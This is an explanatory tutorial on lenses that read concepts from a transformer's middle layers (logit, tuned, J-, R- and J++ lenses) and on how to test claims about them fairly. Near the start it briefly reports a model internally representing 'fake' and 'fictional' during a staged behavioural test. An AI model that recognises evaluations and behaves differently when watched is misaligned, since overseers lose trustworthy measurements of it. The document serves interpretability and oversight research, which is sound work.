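# How to judge whether a lens detects a concept inside a transformer

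## How a lens reads words from a transformer's middle layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers and produce output text only from the last one. A lens takes the model's internal state at an earlier layer and turns it into a ranked list of words. Researchers search these lists for concepts that the model computes but does not write down. In one example relevant to safety work, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in a model's middle layers during a staged test of its behavior.

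The first lens dates from 2020, and many variants have followed. The blog post *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) arranges them in a family tree and loosely defines a lens as having output that is "somewhat human-interpretable, maybe causally relevant". People who introduce a new lens often claim that it finds unspoken concepts earlier and more clearly than older ones. Testing such a claim requires knowing what a lens does with the numbers inside the model. The best-known lenses apply at most one simple linear step to those numbers, then run the model's own final operation early.

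### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Given the prompt "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", a capable model continues with "red". To do this, it should need to work out that the planet is Mars, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Mars is then an *intermediate concept*.

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Vocabularies have grown since then. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, used models with vocabularies of 128,256 to 262,144 tokens. If each word of the Mars prompt is one token, the prompt has ten token positions. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary to come next. At "is", for example, it outputs one probability for "red" and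 another for "blue".

Between input and output, the model keeps one vector at each position, a list of numbers of fixed length. This vector is the *residual stream*. In the largest GPT-2 it has 1,600 entries. A layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, an update that Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write as

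hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

where hₗ is the vector at layer l and Fₗ is the layer's contribution. The plus sign matters. A layer edits what the earlier layers left behind and does not start afresh, and this is a large part of why lenses work at all.

Layers also use a mechanism called attention to move information between positions, but only from earlier positions to later ones. The vector at "is" can therefore draw on the whole prompt, while the vector at "planet" cannot reflect the word "fourth", which comes later. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, so a ten-token prompt produces 480 vectors, and a researcher can apply a lens to any of them.

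The model turns its final vector into a prediction using the *unembedding matrix*, W_U, which has one row per token. In GPT-2, that is 50,257 rows of 1,600 numbers. The model first normalizes the vector to a standard scale, then takes its dot product with each row to get a score, called a logit, for each token. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, without changing their order. "Red" gets a high logit when the normalized vector points in a similar direction to the "red" row, so W_U works as a dictionary between directions and words. But during training, the model applies W_U only to the final vector, so it may not give sensible words for a vector from layer 20.

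### The logit lens

In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger tried it anyway. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took vectors from the middle of GPT-2 and put them through the model's own last step:

logit lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(hₗ))

The lens uses only parts of the model itself, so it needs no training. Its output made sense surprisingly often. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, somewhat later layers gave shallow guesses (words of the right part of speech or register), and layers after those gave better ones. For a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper that stopped after "an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" at a middle layer and the correct "oregressive" at later layers. After "model with 175", the early guess was "million", which was reasonable, though the text had "billion".

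Applied to the Mars prompt, the logit lens gives a *readout*, which is the vocabulary ranked by score for one layer and one token position. Whoever uses the lens has to choose this *readout position*. A common choice is the last token of the prompt, which is "is" in the Mars prompt. *Silent Dissent* applies its lenses at the last token because the answer begins there. The token "Sun" would also be defensible, since the model has processed the whole description of the planet by then. "Planet" would not be, for the reason given above, and failing to find Mars there would not be evidence against any lens.

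Suppose that the readout at "is", after some middle layer, begins with "planet", "Mars", "color", "red", "Earth". A token's *rank* is its place in this list, with 1 at the top, so Mars has rank 2. A token is in the *top k* if its rank is k or better. Mars is therefore in the top 2 and the top 5, but it is not the top token. nostalgebraist looked at ranks as well as top guesses, reasoning that a layer with the right answer in its top 10 has already narrowed down 50,257 candidates a great deal. Even the top 100, the cutoff *Silent Dissent* uses, is only 0.04 to 0.08 percent of its models' vocabularies. Rank is relative, so Mars can move up because its own score rose or because the scores of the tokens above it fell.

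According to nostalgebraist, there are two reasons to expect the last layer's dictionary to work on a middle layer. Because each layer adds to the vector, the easiest thing for the model to learn is to leave most of it unchanged, and directions then keep their meaning from layer to layer. The usual training penalty on large weights also favors many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees that the dictionary will work. One can imagine a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors at each layer before doing anything else. It would contain the same information, but the logit lens would return gibberish.

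The update equation gives the final vector as hₗ plus the sum of everything that the layers after l add. The logit lens sets that sum to zero. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that this assumes a middle layer already stores a concept along the direction the concept will have at the output. If a model stores Mars along some other direction at layer 15, and later layers turn it into the output direction, the logit lens readout at layer 15 will not show Mars even though the model has already computed it.

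In an example from nostalgebraist's original logit lens post, a text uses the word "plasma" twice in near-identical phrases. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word stayed far down the lens's ranking until the very last layers. The model had evidently kept the word somewhere, and nostalgebraist cautioned that the lens shows only part of what is going on. A word missing from the lens's top rankings is therefore weak evidence that the concept is missing from the model, a limitation that later lenses tried to address.

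### The tuned lens

The logit lens worked less well outside GPT-2. In 2021, nostalgebraist found that it extracted little of use from GPT-Neo. Belrose and colleagues reported that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. In the Mars example, the lens would rank "is" first at the position of "is".

They gave two explanations. The later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, and then leaving it out shifts every readout in the same way. The directions may also drift, so that the numbers in the vector vary together in one pattern at layer 10 and in quite another at the end. A learned offset bₗ can correct the average, and a learned matrix Aₗ can translate the directions:

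tuned lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

The tuned lens has an affine map for each layer, consisting of a matrix Aₗ and an offset. In a model with vectors of 1,600 numbers, each Aₗ has 2.56 million entries. The tuned lens doesn't change the dictionary W_U.

To train the maps, Belrose and colleagues froze the model and ran it over ordinary text. Each Aₗ began as the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, so a new tuned lens starts out as a logit lens. Training then took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, with the aim of minimizing

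E[ KL( final output distribution ‖ tuned lens distribution at layer l ) ]

E is the average over the text. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the second distribution approximates the first, and it is zero when the two are identical. Belrose and colleagues used the model's own output as the target, rather than the right answer from a dataset, so that training would not reward the maps for learning things the model itself has not learned.

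This objective suits the tuned lens's original purpose, studying how a model's prediction takes shape from layer to layer, but it is an odd choice for finding Mars. At "is", the final distribution puts most of its weight on "red". The objective therefore favors a tuned lens that ranks "red" first at layer 15 over one that ranks "Mars" first, even if the model has computed Mars by then. Gurnee and colleagues make the related criticism that the objective is correlational, not causal, because it rewards the map for using any pattern in the vector that correlates with the final output, whether or not later layers use that pattern.

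### The J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It also puts a matrix between the middle layer and the dictionary, but they measure this matrix instead of training it to predict anything.

The measurement starts from a small change to the vector at layer l and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at that position and, through attention, at later positions. For small changes the relation is approximately linear, so a matrix can describe it, with each entry giving how much one number in the final vector moves when one number in the middle vector moves. This matrix of derivatives is the Jacobian. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in a neural network, yields it at the cost of one backward pass for every entry of the final vector. Gurnee and colleagues then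 average:

Jₗ = E[ ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t) ]

The average runs over the starting position t, over t itself and all later positions t′ in the same text, and over a corpus of a thousand sequences of 128 tokens each, drawn from text resembling the model's training data. The result is one square matrix per layer, which goes into the familiar formula:

J-lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Jₗhₗ))

Averaging over many contexts is central to the method. On the Mars prompt alone, pushing the vector at layer 20 toward Mars would raise the score of "red", because the later layers are looking up the planet's color. In a text about space probes, the same push might raise "rover" or "orbit". If the method works as intended, the push's common effect across contexts is to make the model more likely to write "Mars" at some point. Gurnee and colleagues describe the average as separating the model's general disposition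 to put a concept into words from how a particular context uses that concept. The method includes later positions for a similar reason, since a concept may affect a word several tokens further on.

The Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, but the lens multiplies the whole vector by it. The lens also replaces many nonlinear layers with a single linear map, and it uses the same map for every prompt. Whether this approximation is good enough has to be tested, and the answer may differ between layer 10 and layer 40.

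Multiplying W_U by Jₗ gives one direction in the residual stream for each token, which Gurnee and colleagues call a J-lens vector. The score for "Mars" depends on how far hₗ points along the Mars direction at that layer. On a question similar to the Mars prompt, they found that the top J-lens token changed from "color" in the earlier layers to "Mars" and then to "red". We would expect this order if the model first represents the type of answer required, then identifies the planet, then its color.

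According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, the J-lens differs in kind from the logit lens and the tuned lens. Those two mainly estimate the next token, while the J-lens characterizes how the current state influences the model's outputs. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, also stresses that an active J-lens pattern does not mean the model is writing the corresponding word. All three lenses rank tokens, but a concept is not always a token. In the review's example, "photo" in a readout could stand for photoperiodism or another word that begins the same way. Mars is a convenient example partly because it is one short, common word.

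The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which Jₗ is the identity matrix I. Since Ihₗ = hₗ, the formula becomes softmax(W_U norm(hₗ)). *U-Space* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, explains that the logit lens treats all the layers after l as the identity, while the J-lens uses a mean Jacobian instead.

The update equation makes it plain why the identity was a sensible first guess. The derivative of hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ) is I + Fₗ′, where Fₗ′ is the Jacobian of the layer's own contribution. For a change that stays at one position, the Jacobian from layer l to the end is a product of such terms, one for each remaining layer:

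(I + F′ of the last layer) × … × (I + Fₗ′)

The logit lens keeps the I in every bracket and drops the other terms. Near the end of the model, few brackets remain, so it drops little. From layer 5 of 48, more than forty remain, and even small dropped terms can add up to a large difference. This is the main theoretical reason to expect a fitted lens to improve most on the logit lens in the earlier layers.

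### The R-lens and the J++ lens

Long products also cause problems for the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues note that its readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. This could mean that the early layers hold no concepts the model could put into words, or that the matrix works poorly that far from the output. Two successors from 2026 are based on the second explanation and obtain the matrix differently.

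The R-lens changes the backward pass to keep errors from building up over the many layers between an early state and the output. It uses rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for tracing a network's output back to its sources. One rule treats the divisor in a normalization step as a constant instead of differentiating through it.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) build the J++ lens by sorting the vectors at each layer into clusters, fitting a separate Jacobian to each cluster, and combining the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also adopt the R-lens rules and filter spurious tokens out of the finished readout. The lens is still a single linear map per layer.

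| Lens | What it does to hₗ before norm and W_U | Where the map comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | nothing (identity matrix) | no fitting |
| Tuned lens | multiplies by Aₗ and adds bₗ | training to match the model's final output |
| J-lens | multiplies by Jₗ | average of Jacobians over a corpus |
| R-lens | multiplies by a modified Jₗ | the same average, with relevance-propagation rules in the backward pass |
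| J++ lens | multiplies by a combined Jₗ | weighted Jacobians of clusters, with the R-lens rules |

Four of the five lenses must be fitted to data, and choices about how to fit them can change the readouts. But all five produce a ranking of the vocabulary at one layer and one position, so we can compare how well they do on the Mars prompt.

### "More clearly" and "earlier"

Better in what respect? Here are invented ranks of "Mars" at the position "is", for two imaginary lenses on the same model.

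| Layer | Rank of "Mars" with lens A | Rank of "Mars" with lens B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,000 | 900 |
| 20 | 300 | 9 |
| 30 | 2 | 8 |
| 40 | 1 | 7 |

Mars enters the top ten tokens at layer 20 with lens B, but not until layer 30 with lens A. Yet lens A eventually ranks Mars first, while lens B never ranks it above seventh, behind six other words that a reader would have to explain away. Lens B therefore shows Mars earlier, but lens A shows it more clearly. "Earlier" and "more clearly" are separate claims about a new lens, and evidence for one may not support the other.

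"More clearly" refers to how high the concept ranks and how reliably it ranks there. A single prompt can show how high it ranks but is weak evidence of reliability, since a lens that ranks Mars first might still miss the intermediate concept in the next fifty questions. "Earlier" refers to the layer at which the concept appears, which depends on what counts as appearing. If the concept only has to be in the top ten, Mars appears ten layers earlier with lens B than with the other lens, but it never reaches lens B's top five.

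## Deciding what the readout is supposed to detect

We could compare lens A with lens B only because we had already chosen "Mars" as the word to look for. Looking for "red" instead might have reversed their ranking. Researchers have scored lenses on three targets: the model's next token, an unspoken intermediate concept, and a direction that the model computes with. A lens can do well on one and badly on another, so a claim that one lens beats another means little until we choose a target.

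### Three targets

Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens to match the next token. With this target, the ideal lens shows "red" on the Mars prompt as soon as the prediction has formed. The target is easy to use because, for any text, the model's own output provides the answer to check against. However, some testers look for the token the model ranks first, while others look for the token that actually comes next in the text, and the two differ whenever the model is wrong.

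If the target is the intermediate concept, a lens gets credit for "Mars" but not for "red". The tester can't determine this concept from the model's output, so they have to know it in advance.

The target can also be a direction that the model computes with, rather than a word in a list. The vector at "is" might point along the lens's "Mars" direction even though no later layer uses that direction. To find out whether later layers use it, a tester changes the vector along that direction and checks whether the model still answers "red".

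Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) gives an example that separates the first two targets. In the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model already retrieves facts about Jordan at the token "Jordan", including basketball and Chicago. The text up to that token doesn't indicate that the sentence will ask for a sport, so "basketball" is an unlikely next word. A lens that shows "basketball" there has detected information the model retrieved, but a next-token test counts it as an error.

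Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens on all three targets, and the ranking of the lenses depended on the target.

| Target | Success on the Mars prompt | Order of the lenses, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | "red" ranks high | tuned lens, logit lens, J-lens |
| Intermediate concept | "Mars" ranks high | J-lens, logit lens, tuned lens |
| Direction the model computes with | changing the "Mars" direction changes the answer | J-lens, with the other two well behind |

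### Agreement with the next token

In an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared each lens with the model's own next-token distribution, layer by layer, using three measures. The first was KL divergence, which the tuned lens's training minimizes. The second was top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the lens and the model rank the same token first. The third was entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. Low entropy on its own does not show agreement, because a lens can be confident and wrong.

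The tuned lens predicted the model's output best at every depth. The J-lens predicted it worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network. In the last few layers, all three lenses converged on the model's prediction.

Gurnee and colleagues call the J-lens's poor showing "a feature rather than a defect". They argue that the J-lens was never optimized to anticipate the output, and that the directions that anticipate it best turned out not to be the ones that best expose or drive the computation behind it. On their Mars prompt, for example, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward. At each layer where the J-lens ranked "Mars" first instead, top-1 accuracy counted this as a miss, although it was what the lens was designed to do. "Mars" did appear in some of the tuned lens's readouts, but below other guesses at the output.

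Nanda's explanation for the difference is that a regression such as the tuned lens also picks up what later layers usually compute from a concept, whereas a Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny change, which triggers little further computation. The Jacobian's readout therefore stays closer to what the vector currently represents.

High scores on this target can also be misleading. In layers 0 to 33, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from its learned offset alone. When they removed the offset, the KL divergence between the two lenses' readouts fell to nearly zero. The offset is the same for every input, so in these layers the tuned lens predicted the output better without reading anything more from the vector.

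### Is this defense fair?

The defense of the J-lens is that it should be graded only on what it is meant to detect, just as a thermometer shouldn't be graded on air pressure. Its formula includes later positions, so its purpose is part of its definition. Gurnee and colleagues also ran two other comparisons in which the J-lens could have performed worse.

But a poor next-token score isn't evidence for the J-lens either, since a lens that returned random words would also disagree with the model's output. If we accept the defense, the next-token comparison can't count for or against the J-lens, and the claim depends entirely on the other two targets. The J-lens can then be refuted only if its supporters accept that doing worse on those targets would count against it.

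Failures on those targets can be explained away too. Nanda and two colleagues tried to replicate the comparisons on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with new prompts suited to its abilities. The multilingual and typo tests replicated, but the poetry and arithmetic tests did not. Nanda thinks experimenter error or the model's weaker abilities could plausibly explain this. Either explanation may be right, but if every failure is explained this way afterward, the test can never count against the lens. Testers can avoid this by first checking that the model can solve the problems.

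The two abilities may also be harder to separate than the defense implies. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) split the J-lens for Qwen3-8B into two versions, one for a vector's effect on the output at its own position and one for its effect on later positions. They scored each version by how many consecutive layers, counting back from the last, rank the true next token first. They also counted the layer-position pairs at which an intermediate concept reaches the top ten.

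| Version of the J-lens | Next-token score | Intermediate-concept score |
|---|---|---|
| Both effects | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Later positions only | 0.63 | 15.02 |
| Own position only | 1.00 | 17.07 |

Dropping the own-position part lowered both the next-token score and the concept score, whereas only the next-token score should have fallen if the next token depended on one part and concepts on the other. The own-position part alone kept about 91 percent of the concept score, which is also hard to reconcile with Nanda's reading of the Anthropic experiments, that most of the J-lens's lead over the logit lens comes from later tokens. Yan and colleagues tested one model and describe their work as still in progress, but the result suggests that very poor next-token agreement can be a warning about the fitted matrix, even when the next token isn't the target.

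### A replication attempt on GPT-2

In 2026 an independent tester compared the J-lens with the logit lens on the two smallest GPT-2 models, and the J-lens did worse almost everywhere. The tester had rewritten the method to run on an ordinary Mac and checked the code in two ways. Replacing Jₗ with the identity matrix gave exactly the same output as the logit lens. The computed derivatives also matched the measured effects of small changes to the vectors, with a relative error below one in a million.

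The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top token on 60 held-out prompts. On the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. The J-lens's median rank for that token was in the thousands in early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two, while the logit lens's was between 1 and 43 at every layer.

In a further test, readouts from layer 9 were compared with each of the next five tokens of the text. The J-lens should have had a better chance here, but it was behind at all five distances, by 8 to 9 nats of log probability. A gap of 8 nats is a factor of about 3,000 in probability.

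The tester then tried five ways of overturning the result.

The first fit used only 30 text sequences, compared with a thousand in the original work. Refitting on 150 sequences changed little. The J-lens's median rank was 11,184 at the first layer and 1,756 at the sixth, and it reached single digits only at the last layer.

**Token frequency.** GPT-2's final step adds a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the input. In a sample of 300,000 tokens, this amount correlated at 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so both lenses favor common tokens. Subtracting it moved the median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. Much of the logit lens's apparent success at that layer therefore came from a bias toward common words, though the J-lens still did worse at all 11 layers after the correction. The correction is harsh,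 however, because the right next token is often a common word.

When the tester kept only the largest 1 percent of the entries in Jₗ, the J-lens now won at 7 of 11 layers, but it was producing almost the same list of tokens for every prompt. The top five tokens were all generic filler, such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts. The list scored well because filler is often close to the right answer. The remaining entries in Jₗ traced back to two positions in GPT-2's vectors that are known for extremely large values.

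The first tokens of a text tend to attract attention whatever their content, and their vectors are unusual. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Anthropic's published code skips the first 16 positions for this reason. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens's average median rank in early layers improved from 8,320 with no positions skipped to 1,937 with 16 skipped and 408 with 32, but it still did worse than the lens it was compared with at every layer. It is reassuring that a twentyfold improvement didn't change which lens did better, but it makes the size of the original gap hard to interpret.

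On the larger GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, the J-lens lost at 22 of 23 layers. Its one reported win was at the first layer, but its rank there was 221 against 220 for the logit lens, so that layer is best treated as a tie. On the next five tokens, the J-lens trailed by 4.97, 6.75, 7.24, 7.18 and 7.28 nats. The tester took the growth with distance as a bad sign for a method meant to capture future words. But every one of these gaps is smaller than those on GPT-2 small, so there is no evidence here that the J-lens falls further behind as models grow.

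### What the GPT-2 result tests

In the original work, Gurnee and colleagues reported that the J-lens predicts the next token worse than the logit lens does. The tester's main test gave the same result on two other models. This is evidence against the claim that the J-lens is a better next-token predictor, but its developers never made that claim.

The test on the next five tokens is closer to the J-lens's stated purpose, and its result is stronger evidence against the lens. The match is still imperfect, because a concept such as Mars may never appear in the text that follows, and most of the next five tokens in ordinary text are grammatical words and punctuation. None of the GPT-2 tests used a prompt with a known intermediate concept, so they did not test the J-lens's main claim.

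The small fitting sample is a weaker explanation for the lens's poor results than it seems. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that a J-lens fitted on only 10 sequences already beat both other lenses at finding intermediate concepts. Nobody has shown that 10 or even 150 sequences are enough for GPT-2, but the refit showed no sign that more data would help.

A model as small as GPT-2 small may rarely work out an intermediate concept, leaving the J-lens nothing to find. But the method can still work on small models. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online guide, reports that the J-lens beat the logit lens on all of the chapter's six sets of intermediate-concept prompts on a small open model.

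The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so a new lens has less to correct there than on BLOOM or OPT. This could explain why the J-lens didn't beat the logit lens, but not why it ranked the right token in the thousands. Another tester, who also found the J-lens behind on GPT-2 medium, suggests that a few directions in the fitted matrix may be responsible. They were about ten times too strong and favored punctuation and grammatical words. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to Jₗ improved next-token agreement at every layer, and at layer 12 it put the J-lens slightly ahead, at 0.294 against 0.275. This suggests that the poor results came at least partly from a problem with the fit on this model.

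### What to write down before running anything

Most of this argument is about what the GPT-2 result means, and the tester could have settled much of it in advance by writing down five entries. The entries below are for a test built around prompts like the Mars one.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | the intermediate concept ("Mars"), not the answer ("red") |
| Model | a named model and version that answers the prompts correctly |
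| Readout position | the last token of the prompt ("is") |
| Comparison | J-lens against logit lens, on the same prompts and layers |
| Failure | the J-lens finds the concept on no more prompts than the logit lens does |

The last entry, which is the hardest to write honestly, should name a result that supporters of the new lens would accept as a loss, along with anything that would void the test, such as a model that can't answer the questions. It also helps to ask what supporters and skeptics each expect. If both predict that the J-lens will lose at predicting the next token, that test won't settle their disagreement.

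## Writing test prompts with a known unspoken concept

Those five entries describe the test as a whole, but each prompt also needs its own record of the text, the unspoken concept, the word that stands for the concept, and the position where the tester will look. The Mars prompt has a weakness because there are only eight planets. A lens that responds to the word "planet" by listing planets will have Mars in its top ten whatever the question asks. Many published prompts have a similar weakness, which a tester can often fix by adding a second, slightly different prompt.

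### What a prompt needs

The tester should choose the concept before seeing any readouts. For the Mars prompt, the largest GPT-2 has 480 possible readouts, and taking the top ten entries from each gives 4,800. Someone who searches that many entries for a relevant word will nearly always find one, and "orbit", "Earth" or "rust" would each look like a success.

The concept should appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. If it is the answer, a lens that only predicts the next token will find it. Gurnee and colleagues followed this rule when building their test sets, and another of their experiments shows how much a mention in the prompt can matter. They had models copy an unrelated sentence and looked for a chosen concept in the J-lens readouts at the copied words. The concept almost never ranked first when the prompt didn't mention it. In two of the three tasks, naming it somewhere in the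 prompt was enough to make it rank first at some layer and position on most trials. Telling the model to concentrate on it added only a little. It is safer to exclude closely related words too, such as "Martian" if the concept is Mars.

Lenses rank tokens, so the concept needs either a single-token name or a stated rule for scoring longer names. Gurnee and colleagues used only single-token words in their six sets. A word that is one token in one model may be two in another, so the tester has to check the token count for each model.

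The tester also has to choose the readout position in advance, and it must be at or after the last word of the clue. *jacobian-lens*, the code that accompanies Gurnee and colleagues' paper, includes the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", where the unspoken concept is Italy. The code applies the lens at the second-to-last token. If each word is one token, that token is "boot", the last word of the clue.

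*The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026) illustrates how much the success rate can rise when researchers are free to choose where to read the lens. It studies models that produce both text and images, using questions such as "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?" The answer is Africa, and the unspoken concept is an elephant. In one model, SenseNova-U1, the J-lens had the concept in its top ten on 4 of 14 questions when read at the description's last word ("animal") and one fixed layer. At the best later token and layer, it did so on all 14. The concept may well be easier to read there, but choosing the best of many places after seeing the results also makes a chance success more likely.

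The same goes for layers. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) selects a range of layers for each model from properties of the lens and held-out text, before anyone looks at the target ranks. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, the range is 34 to 75.

The model has to be able to answer the question, or there may be no concept for a lens to find. *The Jacobian lens* reports that on a model with 0.8 billion parameters, both the J-lens and the logit lens score close to zero on the two hardest prompt sets, poetry and association. Scores this low give little evidence about which lens is better.

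### The six J-lens prompt sets

Gurnee and colleagues compared lenses on six sets of prompts. The R-lens evaluation uses five similar sets and leaves out order of operations. The arithmetic example in the table comes from elsewhere in Gurnee and colleagues' paper, and the other examples come from the R-lens evaluation.

| Set | Example | Unspoken concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multihop | "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" | Mars |
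| Multilingual | "lo opuesto de 'grande' es" (the opposite of "big" is) | small |
| Association | a woman can't buy groceries without strangers whispering and holding up their phones | fame |
| Order of operations | (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 = | 21, 42 |
| Poetry | "A wagging tail came bounding through the fog," | dog |
| Typo | "We made a reservation at our favorite resturant" | restaurant |

According to *jacobian-lens*, Anthropic wrote the released test prompts, which are synthetic. Anthropic also developed the J-lens. This overlap is normal for a first paper and not a sign of anything improper, but it is a good reason for other testers to write their own prompts.

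**Multihop** prompts test whether a lens can show the middle step of a two-step factual question. They come closest to the definition of an intermediate concept, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the model took the middle step. Asked for the color of the planet fourth from the Sun, a model might go straight to "red" because people so often call Mars the red planet. Testing the two steps separately can help detect this. If the model answers the combined question but can't complete "the planet fourth from the Sun is", it probably reached "red" without identifying Mars.

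The multilingual set tests whether a model works through English when the prompt is in another language. In the Spanish example, the answer is "pequeño" and the target is "small". Because the two words mean the same thing, their rows in the unembedding matrix may well be similar, so a lens that had only picked up the coming answer could also rank "small" highly. To check for this, the tester can compare the rank of "small" with that of the French "petit", which is just as close in meaning. The tester can also check the order in which the words appear across layers. On a similar Chinese prompt, Gurnee and colleagues found "opposite" in the readouts first, then "big" or "large", and only then the Chinese answer. If similarity to the answer were the whole explanation, we would expect the English word and the answer to appear at about the same layers.

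Association prompts have no question or answer. The tester reads the passage, decides that it is about fame, and assumes that the model represents that concept too. If "fame" appears in the readout, the result is meaningful because the word isn't in the passage and the next token is only a period. If it doesn't appear, we can't tell whether the lens missed the concept or the model never associated the passage with that word, since "celebrity" or "famous" would fit just as well. Asking the model separately what the passage is about would show only that it can work out the concept when asked.

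Arithmetic prompts have unambiguous intermediate results. The brackets give 21, doubling gives 42, and adding 7 gives the answer, 49. On Claude Opus 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found these three numbers in the J-lens readouts at successively later layers. However, readouts can also include nearby numbers. When a model silently counted a line of 40 characters, the readouts contained "forty" but also 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". A lens that conveys only a number's rough size could therefore still get the right number into the top ten. The tester should also decide beforehand whether "nine" counts as 9.

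A model may also use different intermediate steps in a calculation than the tester expects. When Gurnee and colleagues traced the same sum in Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found a "doubled" concept but never "2" itself. A tester looking for "2" would have recorded a miss, even though the lens had shown the step in another form.

Poetry prompts test whether the model plans a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. "Dog" rhymes with "fog", but "wagging tail" also suggests a dog, so a hit could come from association and not planning. A first line that ends in "fog" and has nothing to do with animals would separate the two. Poetry also stretches the rule about the answer, because the model is supposed to write "dog" eventually, though not as the next token. The tester can let the model finish each couplet and keep only the prompts where the couplet ends with the target word.

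Typo prompts are the least demanding for the model because the target word is almost in the input. "Resturant", for example, is one letter short of "restaurant". These prompts are useful for testing whether a lens can show a word that the model has recognized from a misspelling, but they involve no reasoning from one fact to another. In one example from the R-lens evaluation, the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4 for the misspelling "aganst", while the J-lens never showed it at that position. This is a clear difference between the two lenses, but it is little evidence of how well they would detect a concept that the model has to infer, such as Mars.

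The six sets test such different things that a single average over them is hard to interpret. A new lens could raise the average by improving only on typos and translations. The R-lens sets also differ because the testers kept only questions the model answered correctly in the multihop and multilingual sets, but did not apply this check to the other three.

### The same passage after two questions

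Gurnee and colleagues' paired-question experiment kept a passage fixed and changed the question in front of it. The question had to come first to affect the readouts in the passage. In one trial, the passage led up to an adjective. One version asked the model to predict the next word, and the other asked which part of speech the next word would be. The researchers applied the J-lens at every token of the passage and counted the positions where the property's label was in the top ten.

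After the next-word question, neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared anywhere, though the model correctly continued with an adjective, "unacceptable". After the other question, adjective-related tokens appeared at three positions. Verb tense followed the same pattern, with "past" appearing only when the question asked when the events took place. For four more properties (British or American spelling, formality, grammatical number and tone), the labels appeared at few or no positions after the next-word question, but at several after the question that asked for the label.

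The passage is the same in both versions, so similarity to its wording can't explain why "adjective" appeared for only one of them.

After the next-word question, the model used the property correctly without its label becoming readable. In a related experiment, a past-tense sentence moved a separate measure of tense by six standard deviations, while "past" remained far down the J-lens ranking. Association prompts may have the same problem, since a model could respond sensibly to the passage about the woman and the phones without "fame" ever appearing in the readout.

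The experiment doesn't fully test for unspoken concepts, though, because when the question asks for the part of speech, "adjective" is the answer and so is no longer unspoken. The phrase "part of speech" might also evoke "adjective" whatever the passage contains. To rule this out, a tester could keep the question and use a passage that leads up to a verb.

### Matched prompts for Mars

The same idea can repair the Mars prompt. Each new prompt below changes one part of the original.

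| Prompt | Unspoken concept | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is | Mars | red |
| the color of the planet third from the Sun is | Earth | blue |
| the number of moons of the planet fourth from the Sun is | Mars | two |

A lens that just lists planets will show Mars for all three prompts. If a lens shows Mars only because the model is about to output "red", it should stop showing Mars on the question about moons. A lens that reads the intermediate concept should rank Mars high for the first and third prompts, and Earth high instead for the second.

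Braun and colleagues built 30 pairs on this principle. In one pair, the first question describes an animal with a long trunk and the second describes a tall plant with a thick trunk. They applied their lens, which draws a picture instead of listing words, to "trunk" in both questions. They counted the pair as a success only if the lens drew an elephant for the first and a tree for the second. A lens that always drew an elephant for "trunk" would be right on half the prompts but on none of the pairs.

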